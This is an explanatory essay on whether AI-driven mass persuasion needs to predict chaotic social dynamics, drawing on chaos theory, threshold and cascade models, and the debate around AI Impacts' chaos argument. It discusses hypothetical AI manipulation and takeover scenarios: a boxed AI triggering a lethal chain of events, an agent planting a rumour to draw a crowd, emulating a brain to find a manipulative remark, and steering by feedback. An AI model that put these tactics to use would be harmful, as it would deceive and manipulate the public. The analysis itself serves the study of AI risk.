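# Whether mass persuasion and manipulation require predicting chaotic social dynamics

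## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Parties, advertisers and governments have long practised it. AI systems that hold millions of conversations at once have revived an old doubt about whether anyone can steer a society whose future nobody can forecast. Some writers argue that mathematical chaos would limit even a superintelligence's ability to do this; others reply that influence seldom needs such forecasts. How much a persuader has to foresee depends on the persuader's goal, and two invented cases show the range.

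Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and its operator wants them to think a little better of a planned tax. Whenever the tax comes up, the chatbot gives slightly more space to the arguments for it. Many users don't change their minds and a few come to like the tax less, but the average opinion of it rises two points on a scale from 0 to 100. The operator can't predict which users will change their minds and doesn't need to. Some chatbots have far more than a million users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million.

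Now suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, needs a crowd outside a parliament on the morning of a particular vote and has only one rumour to work with. A few hundred people have to believe the rumour and repeat it, their friends have to care, and most of those friends will turn out only if they expect others to. A bigger news story the evening before could draw attention away from the rumour, and a protest the day after the vote would be useless.

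The chatbot affects each person separately. Its total influence is roughly the number of people reached times the average change in each, and one user's resistance doesn't affect the next user. The rumour spreads through people who influence each other, so each response becomes part of the situation the next person faces. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes* (2011) describes a large class of such situations, including bank failures, fads and social movements, in which a person chooses between two options and the payoff depends on what others choose. Social influence makes these outcomes harder to predict, because a small early difference in who joins changes everyone else's reasons for joining. Real campaigns usually combine the two routes. For example, a user persuaded by the chatbot may then argue with a spouse.

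### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a known bias. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence and leaves the person free to reject them. Coercion is separate because it works by forcibly restricting the person's options.

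Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds cases that each account misses. For example, the trickery account misses nagging and peer pressure, which are hardly hidden and need not involve a trick, and the pressure account misses pure misdirection, which puts no pressure on anyone.

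The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters a great deal for ethics and law. It matters less for the forecasting question, because honest and dishonest messages both have to reach people, who react in different ways and only sometimes pass the message on. Akbulut and colleagues accordingly measure changes in belief and behaviour without separating the effects of manipulative tactics from those of ordinary argument.

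The choice of target matters more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), describes harmful manipulation as distorting beliefs or behaviour "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". In a large population, one person's odd reaction may offset another's, but a persuader who targets a single minister has to predict that minister's reaction correctly.

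### Chaos, randomness and ignorance

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so detailed forecasts fail after a limited time. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows how quickly this can happen, using a ball that bounces among three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is at least 5 cm. The ball always leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrived.

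Suppose two launches of the ball differ sideways by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits surfaces that face slightly different ways, at an angle of at least d/R to each other. Reflection doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, the two paths are at least 2L/R × d apart, which is 5d with these measurements. Each further bounce multiplies the separation by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5^N × d.

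If the original error is the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, twelve bounces enlarge it to about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the launch a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out precision much below the size of an atom.

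The general form of this growth is

gap(t) ≈ gap(0) × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. In a chaotic system it is positive. Exponential growth is not enough by itself, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a quantity that simply rises by a tenth at every step. Two such quantities drift apart exponentially, and yet the behaviour is not chaotic, because nothing folds the paths back into a confined space where they mix. By the same reasoning, a post whose audience doubles every hour is growing fast, which is no evidence of chaos.

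A failed forecast also doesn't establish chaos, because the forecaster may have lacked data or used a poor model. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts predicting the return of a comet with predicting the roll of a die. More effort improves the comet forecast, but even a perfect forecast for the die gives only probabilities and leaves a good deal of error about the individual roll. The remaining error comes from inherent randomness, the variation in outcomes that would persist even if the forecaster knew everything knowable beforehand.

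Chaos is one source of randomness. The pinball table's rules involve no chance, but no one can get the information needed to predict the thirteenth bounce, so its outcome is effectively random. Randomness can also arise without chaos, as in the decay of a radioactive atom.

In practice, irreducible error is hard to distinguish from error that comes from ignorance. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can be sure of having removed all the error that comes from ignorance, so claims about what is "unpredictable" hold only relative to the data and methods available at the time. The amount of irreducible error also depends on the question. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) treats it as a property of the prediction task alone, regardless of the forecaster's method. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to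 predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when.

### Why an average can outlast a detailed forecast

Weather is the standard natural example of chaos. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an AI weather model whose forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for about nine days. Meteorologists have long put the limit for any forecast at roughly two weeks, though that figure is now disputed. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) found starting conditions from which an AI model reproduced the weather of 2020 with some skill out to 33 days. They found those conditions by working backwards from the weather that occurred, which no forecaster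 can do in real time.

We can predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January without a 33-day weather forecast. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007), an explainer from the United Nations' climate panel, compares this to predicting that men in industrialised countries die at an average age of about 75, the figure at the time, even though it is impossible to predict the age at which a particular man will die. Chaos may change the day a storm arrives and the path it takes, but the region's average temperature and rainfall stay about the same because they depend on background conditions such as sunlight and greenhouse gases. If those conditions change, the averages shift in a direction that physicists can work out.

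Ten tosses of a fair coin often give seven heads, but a million tosses will almost always give between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent heads, because deviations in one direction offset those in the other. This works only because the tosses are independent. If each toss tended to match the one before it, runs of heads would build up and the average would settle far more slowly, or perhaps not at all.

In some chaotic systems, even the average is unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a system's statistics can themselves change unpredictably over time, and that a system may have several quite different patterns of behaviour and fall into one or another depending on how it started. The climate comparison alone therefore doesn't establish whether averages in a society are predictable. Opinion on a tax might behave like July temperatures, or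 its usual level might change abruptly after a scandal.

### Average effects and the units that measure them

To measure a message's effect, researchers usually assign people at random to two groups, only one of which receives the message. Everyone then answers the same question, and the difference between the two group means is the average effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything else, including the news they have seen that week, so the average effect is a difference from what would otherwise have happened. The chatbot's operator can therefore know that the tax will be two points more popular than it would have been, even with no idea how popular it will be.

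Suppose 2,000 people take part and rate the tax from 0 to 100. Those who read the message average 53, and the others average 50. The average effect is 3 percentage points (pp), meaning points on the 0–100 scale. The same unit is also used for shares of people, so a rise in support from 50 to 53 per cent of voters is 3 pp, although it is a 6 per cent increase in the number of supporters. The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group did. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that also leaned to one side, so the measured effect is what talking to the AI added beyond the cards.

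Whether 3 pp is a lot depends partly on how widely opinions already differ, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the mean. If the SD of opinions on the tax is 25 points, an effect of 3 pp equals 0.12 SD. A randomly chosen reader of the message would then be more favourable than a randomly chosen non-reader about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect.

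The same three-point average can also come from shifts that mean very different things for a society. Everyone might have moved by three points, one person in ten might have moved by thirty while the rest did not move, or half the readers might have gone up by ten while the other half went down by four.

R² measures how good a forecast of individual outcomes is. Its formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the mean).

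R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that gives the overall mean for every case, so Martin and colleagues read it as the share of the variation that a model explains. In the tax example, knowing who read the message would give an R² of about 0.004 for people's opinions. Yet with half a million people in each group, chance would typically shift the measured effect by only about 0.05 percentage points. A persuader can know almost nothing about any individual and still know the average effect very precisely, at least for the population and month measured.

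### Four aims that need different amounts of foresight

The chatbot's operator wants to shift an average. To do that, the operator has to know that the message moves people in the intended direction, know roughly how strong the effect is, and be able to reach enough people. Testing the message on a sample provides most of this, if the wider public responds as the sample did.

To tip a close decision, a campaign has to shift enough votes to overcome the margin. Suppose a campaign in a referendum with a million votes reaches 200,000 voters and switches a net one in a hundred of them from No to Yes. Those 2,000 switches close the gap by 4,000 votes, because each one takes a vote from No and adds one to Yes. The campaign changes the result only if No would otherwise have won by fewer than 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. It can do this without knowing which voters will switch, but it has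 to either judge the margin, which opinion polls rarely measure so finely, or push in many close contests and accept that it will tip only a few. When a committee of nine makes the decision, averages help little, and the persuader has to predict how particular members will respond.

The agent with its rumour has to start one particular cascade, on a fixed subject and by a fixed date. A persuader who would accept any cascade has a far easier task. If each rumour had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of taking off, a hundred rumours would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, but the persuader could not choose which rumour succeeded or when. Forecasting whether a chosen rumour will take off means predicting how people will influence one another before the cascade begins. Researchers use mathematical models of cascades to study how far this is possible.

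The more steps a plan has, the harder it is to keep on course. If each of ten steps has an independent 90 per cent chance of going as foreseen, all ten will do so about 35 per cent of the time. Much depends on whether the planner can correct along the way. Heninger notes that professional pinball players mostly keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the board by catching it on a flipper, aiming it up a ramp that returns it, and catching it again. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so the player never has to predict more than one shot. A political planner who can measure opinion after every move and adjust the next one corrects errors in much the same way. The planner can't do this if the steps are irreversible or the results show only at the end.

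## The argument from chaos theory and the replies to it

Heninger and Johnson published a detailed version of the argument in 2023 through AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) opens with a story that the two authors knew only from conversation. Someone keeps an advanced AI in a box and talks to it. One of its remarks makes that person use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, until somebody has built microscopic factories capable of killing everyone. The authors think chaos theory makes this story ridiculous. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

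1. A planner who works through a long chain of people has to predict how each of them will respond.
2. Somewhere in the chain, the response depends on a chaotic process.
3. No intelligence can predict the particular course of a chaotic process beyond a limited time.
4. A plan fails if its later steps depend on an outcome that the planner couldn't predict.
5. Therefore no intelligence can make such a plan work reliably.

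Premise 3 has the firmest support, because it follows from the mathematics. If errors grow as e^(λt), a forecast stays useful for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error).

As with the pinball, better measurement extends the forecast only a little, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the initial measurement's precision. If errors double every day, measuring a million times more precisely adds only twenty days.

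Premise 2 is a factual claim about societies, and AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) offers little evidence for it. The paper looks for chaos at every scale from molecules upwards, but the authors say they have little expertise on society, and they give only two examples from it. Traffic flow can vary chaotically, although engineers design roads to prevent this. Some studies also report chaos in financial markets, but the authors are sceptical because chaos is hard to tell from noise in a system with so many parts. They prefer to call markets anti-inductive, meaning that once someone finds a pattern, traders exploit it until it disappears.

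Neither example concerns opinions, votes or rumours. Traffic also shows that much can stay predictable in a chaotic system, since commuters know the road will be slow at half past eight even if nobody can predict where the next jam will form. The point about markets may matter more to a persuader. Even without chaos, a slogan that works because it is new could stop working once every party has copied it.

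### Emulating a single mind

AI Impacts makes a separate claim about individuals. In one imagined scenario, a manipulator copies a person's brain into a computer (whole brain emulation), tries thousands of opening remarks on the copy, resetting it after each one, and then uses the most successful remark on the real person. This works only if the person reacts as the copy did. If the relevant brain activity is chaotic, the two will diverge, however accurate the copy is. AI Impacts estimates that the copy can predict the person for at most about a second, and applies the same reasoning to images or phrases tuned to trigger one precise response.

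The evidence for chaos is strongest in small groups of nerve cells. In one experiment on guinea pigs that AI Impacts cites, uncertainty about the state of connected neurons doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Evidence for the whole brain is mixed. Some studies of ordinary electrical activity find signs of chaos, while others reproduce similar patterns with noise. The clearest whole-brain example is an epileptic seizure, during which uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a copy a million times more accurate would track the original for another 6 to 10 seconds. The limit might therefore be several seconds rather than one, which is still shorter than most conversations.

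Chaos in the neurons matters for persuasion only to the extent that it affects the behaviour the persuader cares about. A man who is asked his name will give it regardless of what his neurons were doing a second earlier. The authors accept that some behaviour is predictable and suggest three reasons. The relevant parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically, the chaos may have stable statistics, and other people can use their own similar brains as a model. They also describe an experiment on rabbits in which activity in the part of the brain that handles smell was chaotic until the animal met a smell it had learned, and then became regular.

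Even an imperfect emulation could improve a manipulator's odds. Suppose the manipulator runs the emulation a thousand times with small random differences, and one opening remark succeeds in 700 runs while another succeeds in 400. The first remark is the better choice, even though nobody can say how the real person will respond. The authors allow that such statistical predictions might be possible, but warn that the odds could also change chaotically. If they are right, chaos rules out a script guaranteed to work on a particular person, but a persuader can still look for a remark that works more often than the alternatives by testing remarks on real people.

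Heninger and Johnson nevertheless think it plausible that the limit on how far people can be manipulated is fairly low. They propose checking this against the most effective brainwashing by humans, but had not done so. One reader replied that people are already easy to manipulate, and that human manipulators don't need superhuman powers of prediction.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), reach a similar conclusion from a weaker premise. They claim only that small differences at the start have large effects later, not that society is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. They argue that a sophisticated forecaster beats a simple one in the short run, but that further ahead both do about as well as a rule of thumb, so extra intelligence helps little. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by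 AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the AI chief executive to have a small advantage at most, because running a company means choosing strategies whose results take years to appear.

Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and economists about 1, compared with 0.85 for the heads of large companies, 0.7 for members of parliament and 0.6 for mayors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

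AI Impacts disagrees with part of this. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is difficult, so it may still take a great deal of skill, even if each further increase in intelligence adds less. The Swedish scores would also look the same if firms and voters accepted somewhat less intelligence in return for charisma. And because the data compare people in different jobs, the data don't show whether the more intelligent mayors were better mayors.

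Barak and Edelman are sceptical about what they call social manipulation, and point out that superior intelligence is of limited use in persuading a dog to give up a bone. But their distinction between short and long horizons seems less reassuring about mass persuasion. A campaign can measure the effect of an advertisement or a chatbot's reply within days, so writing one is a short-term task, and they list marketing among the fields in which they expect AI to surpass humans. Their argument applies much more to a ten-year plan to change a country's politics than to the individual messages.

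Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more definite prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that in both areas much of the error is irreducible and trained people are already close to the limit. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they contrast forecasting, which needs good data and training but relatively little computation, with chess, where calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

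They consider the condition about self-interest important. They point out that participants in some tests of AI persuasion gave up nothing, because researchers only asked whether they believed a claim, while others gave up only a little, such as a £20 bonus donated to charity. Success in such tests doesn't show that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. This criticism is fair, but it also narrows the prediction. A citizen who comes to like a planned tax a little more gives up nothing by saying so, and even changing a vote requires no obvious personal sacrifice. The prediction could therefore be entirely correct even if AI moved public opinion a long way.

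### Whether the argument proves too much

Humans live in the same unpredictable world, and they have carried out plans that took years and involved thousands of people, including landing on the Moon. If chaos made long plans impossible for a superintelligence, it would make them impossible for humans too. The argument can limit AI without ruling out human achievements only if humans have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth using. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a similar claim about forecasting and persuasion. AI Impacts does not claim this much, and doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

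Scott Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the further premise. He argues that evolution did not select early humans for the best possible forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if human brains had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that they never meant a biological limit. They say that human ability depends on tools, and that better polling or training can reduce the remaining error. This answers the evolutionary objection, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because any advance in AI may also improve the human forecasters it is compared with.

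Forecasting contests offer a partial test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

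Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, a gap that could be due to chance. About a year earlier, they had led by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, that claim went further than these results, which showed only parity. Parity could mean that both sides had reached a ceiling, or that AI was improving rapidly and had just caught up. The second explanation is more likely because the gap closed so quickly. If so, AI should pull clearly ahead in later rounds.

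The results also depend on which questions are asked. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that some of ForecastBench's platform questions can be answered with just a good database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's own report that many forecasters think AI still struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. Elections in well-polled countries probably fall between these two kinds of question.

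A persuader seldom has to forecast a whole election, only the difference a message makes. Contests between AI and expert human persuaders test that skill more directly.

### Routes that avoid the chaos

Premise 4 assumes that the planner has chosen a plan with an unpredictable step. A comment on Heninger's pinball essay objects that his calculation describes a ball bouncing without a player, so it can't establish a limit on how well anyone plays. A player can avoid the chaos by catching the ball on a flipper. A reader of Heninger and Johnson makes the same point about advice from an AI, noting that someone who wants a problem solved can ask for a plan that doesn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

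AI Impacts acknowledges that people can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant to their goal. It also suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos, because planning is easier in a predictable world. A political campaigner, for example, might buy advertisements that reach a known number of voters instead of hoping that a video spreads by itself. An organiser who needs a crowd could hire coaches and collect promises of attendance from trade union branches.

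The predictable route may, however, cost more and be easier to notice. For example, a protest doesn't look spontaneous if a thousand people arrive in hired coaches. Some goals have no predictable route, such as when the persuader has no money or when success depends on one particular judge changing her mind. The reply therefore refutes the claim that chaos makes every large plan fail, but whether a predictable route exists depends on the case.

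### Control without long forecasts

A planner can also go through an unpredictable step and correct errors as they appear, which is called steering by feedback. The comment on Heninger's essay gives two physical examples. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays upright without any prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough. In experimental fusion reactors, fast and fairly simple control systems hold in place a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The commenter concludes that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another.

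According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires the ability to supply a signal of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. The controller must also act faster than the Lyapunov time, roughly the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor. Weather control, for instance, would require new interventions every day because new uncertainties keep growing.

A little algebra makes the second condition more precise. If the time between corrections is τ, errors grow by a factor of e^(λτ) in that time. If each correction leaves a fraction r of the error in place, the error shrinks from one round to the next only when

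r × e^(λτ) < 1.

Suppose errors in a campaign's plan double every week and each correction removes 60 per cent of them, so that r is 0.4. With weekly corrections, the error left after each correction is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times the error left after the previous one, so the plan stays on course. With corrections every four weeks, the factor is 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, and the plan soon fails. Corrections at that interval would have to remove about 94 per cent of the error each time to stop it from growing. New disturbances prevent the error from reaching zero, but frequent correction can keep it within bounds.

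The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, model a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to a changing environment and bears a cost for each adjustment. They calculate how much the decision-maker gains from accurate forecasts at each time horizon, and find that short-run accuracy can matter more than long-run accuracy, even when adjustment costs are high. The American Economic Association's summary contrasts this decision-maker with farmers, who choose a crop once and can't change it if the season turns out dry.

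A year-long campaign resembles the decision-maker in the model, while a leaflet delivered the night before a vote resembles the farmer's crop. The comparison is limited because the model is about adapting to an environment, not steering it. Voters and rival parties can also react to what the persuader does, whereas the weather does not react to a farmer.

### Could a persuader meet the conditions?

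Persuaders can most easily counter disturbances that are themselves messages. A political party can answer a rival's advertisement or correct a misunderstanding, but it can't undo a bank failure or a war. The problem could be worse inside a single brain. AI Impacts argues that if chaos amplifies uncertainty all the way up from individual atoms, complete control would require microscopic inputs at particular places in the brain, more than once a second. But if that amplification stops at some intermediate scale, the important disturbances come from outside the person, and an outsider might be able to counter them. In either case, ordinary persuaders don't need complete control. A chatbot that reads and answers a user's objections can adjust its argument every few seconds, and it only has to affect what the user believes at the end.

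Speed is harder to judge, because AI Impacts gives no estimate of how fast errors grow in forecasts of public opinion. Monthly polls may be enough if errors double every few months, but they are useless if a rumour can change direction within an hour. The measurements must also be precise. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a campaign that relied on one could easily miss a two-point shift in opinion. Online platforms supply data within minutes, but mostly on clicks and shares, which may have little to do with what people believe.

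Physical examples such as the vibrating pendulum also leave out opponents, but a persuader faces journalists, rival parties and friends who disagree. One reader of Heninger and Johnson points out that other people who respond more quickly can cancel an intervention, even if they are less intelligent. Another observes that control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller stays in contact with it. If an AI can influence someone only by constantly correcting its approach, a few days without a phone might end the influence.

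### Which aims pass through chaotic steps

AI Impacts itself concludes that someone has to check each system separately to find out how chaotic it is and whether a planner can avoid or control the chaos. A planner who wants to shift an average needs to know whether people influence one another strongly enough to make that average jump unpredictably.

In a close vote, an unexpected event in the final week may move more votes than the campaign does, whether or not the event arose from chaos. A persuader trying to tip the result therefore needs to know how much results usually shift late in a campaign.

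The argument from chaos seems strongest against starting one particular cascade, because whether it spreads may depend on what a few people do in the first hour. Experiments that run the same situation in several separate crowds can measure how much the outcomes differ. For a plan of many steps, the important quantity is how fast errors grow between chances to correct them. A persuader who can test each move on a small group before using it widely gets many such chances, while one who depends on surprise may get none.

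## Mathematical models of separate and linked decisions

Four simple models show how much uncertainty remains when people decide separately, and how much more can arise when they respond to one another. Each leaves out most of real life, so anyone can work out exactly what stays unpredictable in the model and why.

### Separate decisions

If N people each receive a message, and the message raises the chance that a person does something by an average of δ, then

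expected extra actions = N × δ.

*Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016) describes the expected number of responses to a traditional advertisement in almost the same way, as the number of people who see it times the probability that each responds. An advertiser can increase responses by making the advertisement more convincing or by showing it to more people, though reaching more people is often harder.

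Suppose a chatbot talks once with each of a million people, and each conversation raises that person's chance of voting for candidate A by 1 percentage point. The expected gain is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 votes. If the people decide independently, the variance of A's total is the sum of the variances of their individual votes. A person who votes for A with probability p contributes p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so the total has a variance of at most 250,000 and a standard deviation of at most 500 votes. A's total among these people will therefore almost always be within about 1,000 votes of its expected value.

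That is enough to tip a close election. Suppose A would otherwise lose by 6,000 votes out of five million. If the roughly 10,000 extra votes all come from people who would have stayed at home, A wins by about 4,000, which is eight standard deviations. If they come from the rival's supporters instead, the margin shifts toward A by about 20,000.

However, the campaign doesn't know the margin in advance. Suppose the polls point to a tie, but the error in the predicted lead has a standard deviation of 2 points, or 100,000 votes. The chatbot changes the winner only if A would otherwise have lost by fewer than 10,000 votes, which has a chance of about 4 per cent. A campaign that used the chatbot in 25 such elections could expect to change the winner in one of them, but couldn't say which.

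The campaign also has to estimate δ. An experiment with 10,000 people in each group would measure it with a typical error of about 0.7 points, so if the result was 1 point, the true effect could easily be zero or 2 points. That error amounts to about 7,000 votes, compared with at most 500 from the chance in people's decisions. To reduce it to 500 votes, the experiment would need about two million people in each group, more than the campaign planned to talk to.

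Most of the uncertainty in this model therefore comes from not knowing the margin or the effect. The rest comes from randomness, and none of it comes from chaos. Because the margin is unknown, tipping a close decision is harder than shifting an average.

All this assumes that people decide independently. If any two people's votes had a correlation of 0.0001, the standard deviation would rise from 500 to about 5,000, because small correlations add up across a million people. A late scandal could produce such a correlation, but it would affect the election result much more than it would affect the chatbot's contribution to that result.

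### Thresholds for joining in

Correlation is a bigger problem when people act because others have acted. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) assigned each person a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, votes and rumours.

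In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a different threshold for rioting, from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0, who will riot alone, breaks a window. That brings in the person with a threshold of 1, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 people riot.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The replacement raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51.

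In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

The crowd stops growing at the first level where F(r) = r. Its final size can also jump suddenly with more realistic sets of thresholds. When the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, a standard deviation just below 12.2 gives about six rioters, and one just above it gives nearly 100. A persuader who surveyed the crowd beforehand would hardly notice such a small difference in the spread of thresholds.

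Looking back doesn't help much either. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the crowd that rioted as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds. Anyone hoping to steer by feedback would therefore learn little from a failed protest about how many people were nearly ready to join it.

The sensitivity resembles chaos but has a different cause. In this version of the model, nobody leaves the riot, so the number of rioters can only rise until it settles, and errors don't keep growing. Anyone who knew all the thresholds could calculate the result by hand. Prediction is hard for a persuader because they don't know the thresholds and because chance affects who turns up.

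Granovetter shows how much the chance makeup of a crowd can matter. If every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city and crowds of 100 form at random, about 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. About another 14 per cent will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city riot on a large scale.

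Chaos becomes possible if people also leave when too many others have joined, as the first followers of a fashion might, because F then falls at high levels of participation. The textbook example is r(t + 1) = 4r(t)[1 − r(t)], where an initial difference of one part in a million typically doubles each time and makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps. So whether linked decisions are chaotic depends on how people respond to a growing crowd.

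A persuader can also exploit the sensitivity. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, a single paid accomplice would make two, which is enough to set off everyone else. The accomplice doesn't need to know who has which threshold. In the randomly formed crowds, a dozen accomplices starting together would get everyone rioting more than nine times in ten, because gaps in the thresholds are rarely wider than that. The persuader pays for more accomplices instead of learning the thresholds in detail, although twelve accomplices are more likely than one to be recognised.

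### When individuals are less consistent

The people in Granovetter's model never act too early or too late. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this by giving each person a probability of taking part,

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. They mostly used m = 0.2, at which people depart from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. They also allowed people to drop out again.

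In Macy and Evtushenko's model, slightly erratic individuals made the crowd more predictable. They simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from a bell curve at the critical point (mean 25, standard deviation 12.2). When people followed their thresholds strictly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly everyone and the others failed, so the standard deviation of participation across crowds was 42 percentage points. When people were slightly erratic, practically every crowd reached full participation within 25 steps, because sooner or later somebody joined before their threshold was met and filled the gap at which a strict crowd would have stopped.

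The effect of erratic behaviour depended heavily on group size. Crowds of 1,000 erratic people reached full participation within about ten steps. In groups of ten, erratic behaviour helped little, and the standard deviation after 100 steps was 21 points, compared with 27 for strict groups, so a persuader working on a small committee can't rely on someone joining by accident.

Individual randomness can also make the outcome harder to predict. When few people are keen to take part, collective action almost always fails if everyone follows their decision rule strictly. If people behave erratically, some occasionally act unprompted and others join them, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Knowing how predictable individuals are is therefore not enough to infer how predictable their society is.

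Thresholds mainly make it hard to start one particular cascade, especially by a fixed date, because even crowds that always succeed eventually need time. The average outcome across many separate crowds is much easier to predict. If a quarter of strict crowds succeed, average participation across a thousand of them will be about 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. A national election may not divide into separate crowds, however. If all the voters watch and respond to the same polls, they behave more like one large crowd than a thousand small ones.

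### Copying people who may know better

Rioters join because numbers make them safer. People also copy others because they assume the others know something. An information cascade is a run of decisions in which people copy earlier choices and disregard what they privately know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people can do this even if they have no wish to conform.

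Suppose people decide one after another whether to take a new medicine, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private hint that is right with probability p = 0.6. Everyone sees what the earlier people chose, but not their hints, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first person follows their own hint. The second person can work out what that hint was, and makes the same choice if their own hint agrees with it. If the two hints disagree, they cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin.

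Now suppose that the first two people both took the medicine and the third person's hint is unfavourable. The third person knows that the first hint was favourable. The second probably was too, although the second person may have received an unfavourable hint and taken the medicine on a coin toss. Combining the two choices with the third person's own hint gives a probability of

(1 + p) ÷ 3 = 0.53

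that the medicine is good. That is more than a half, so the third person takes it in spite of the hint. Because the third person would have taken the medicine whatever the hint had been, the choice tells the fourth person nothing new. The fourth person is in exactly the same position as the third and also takes it, as does everyone afterwards.

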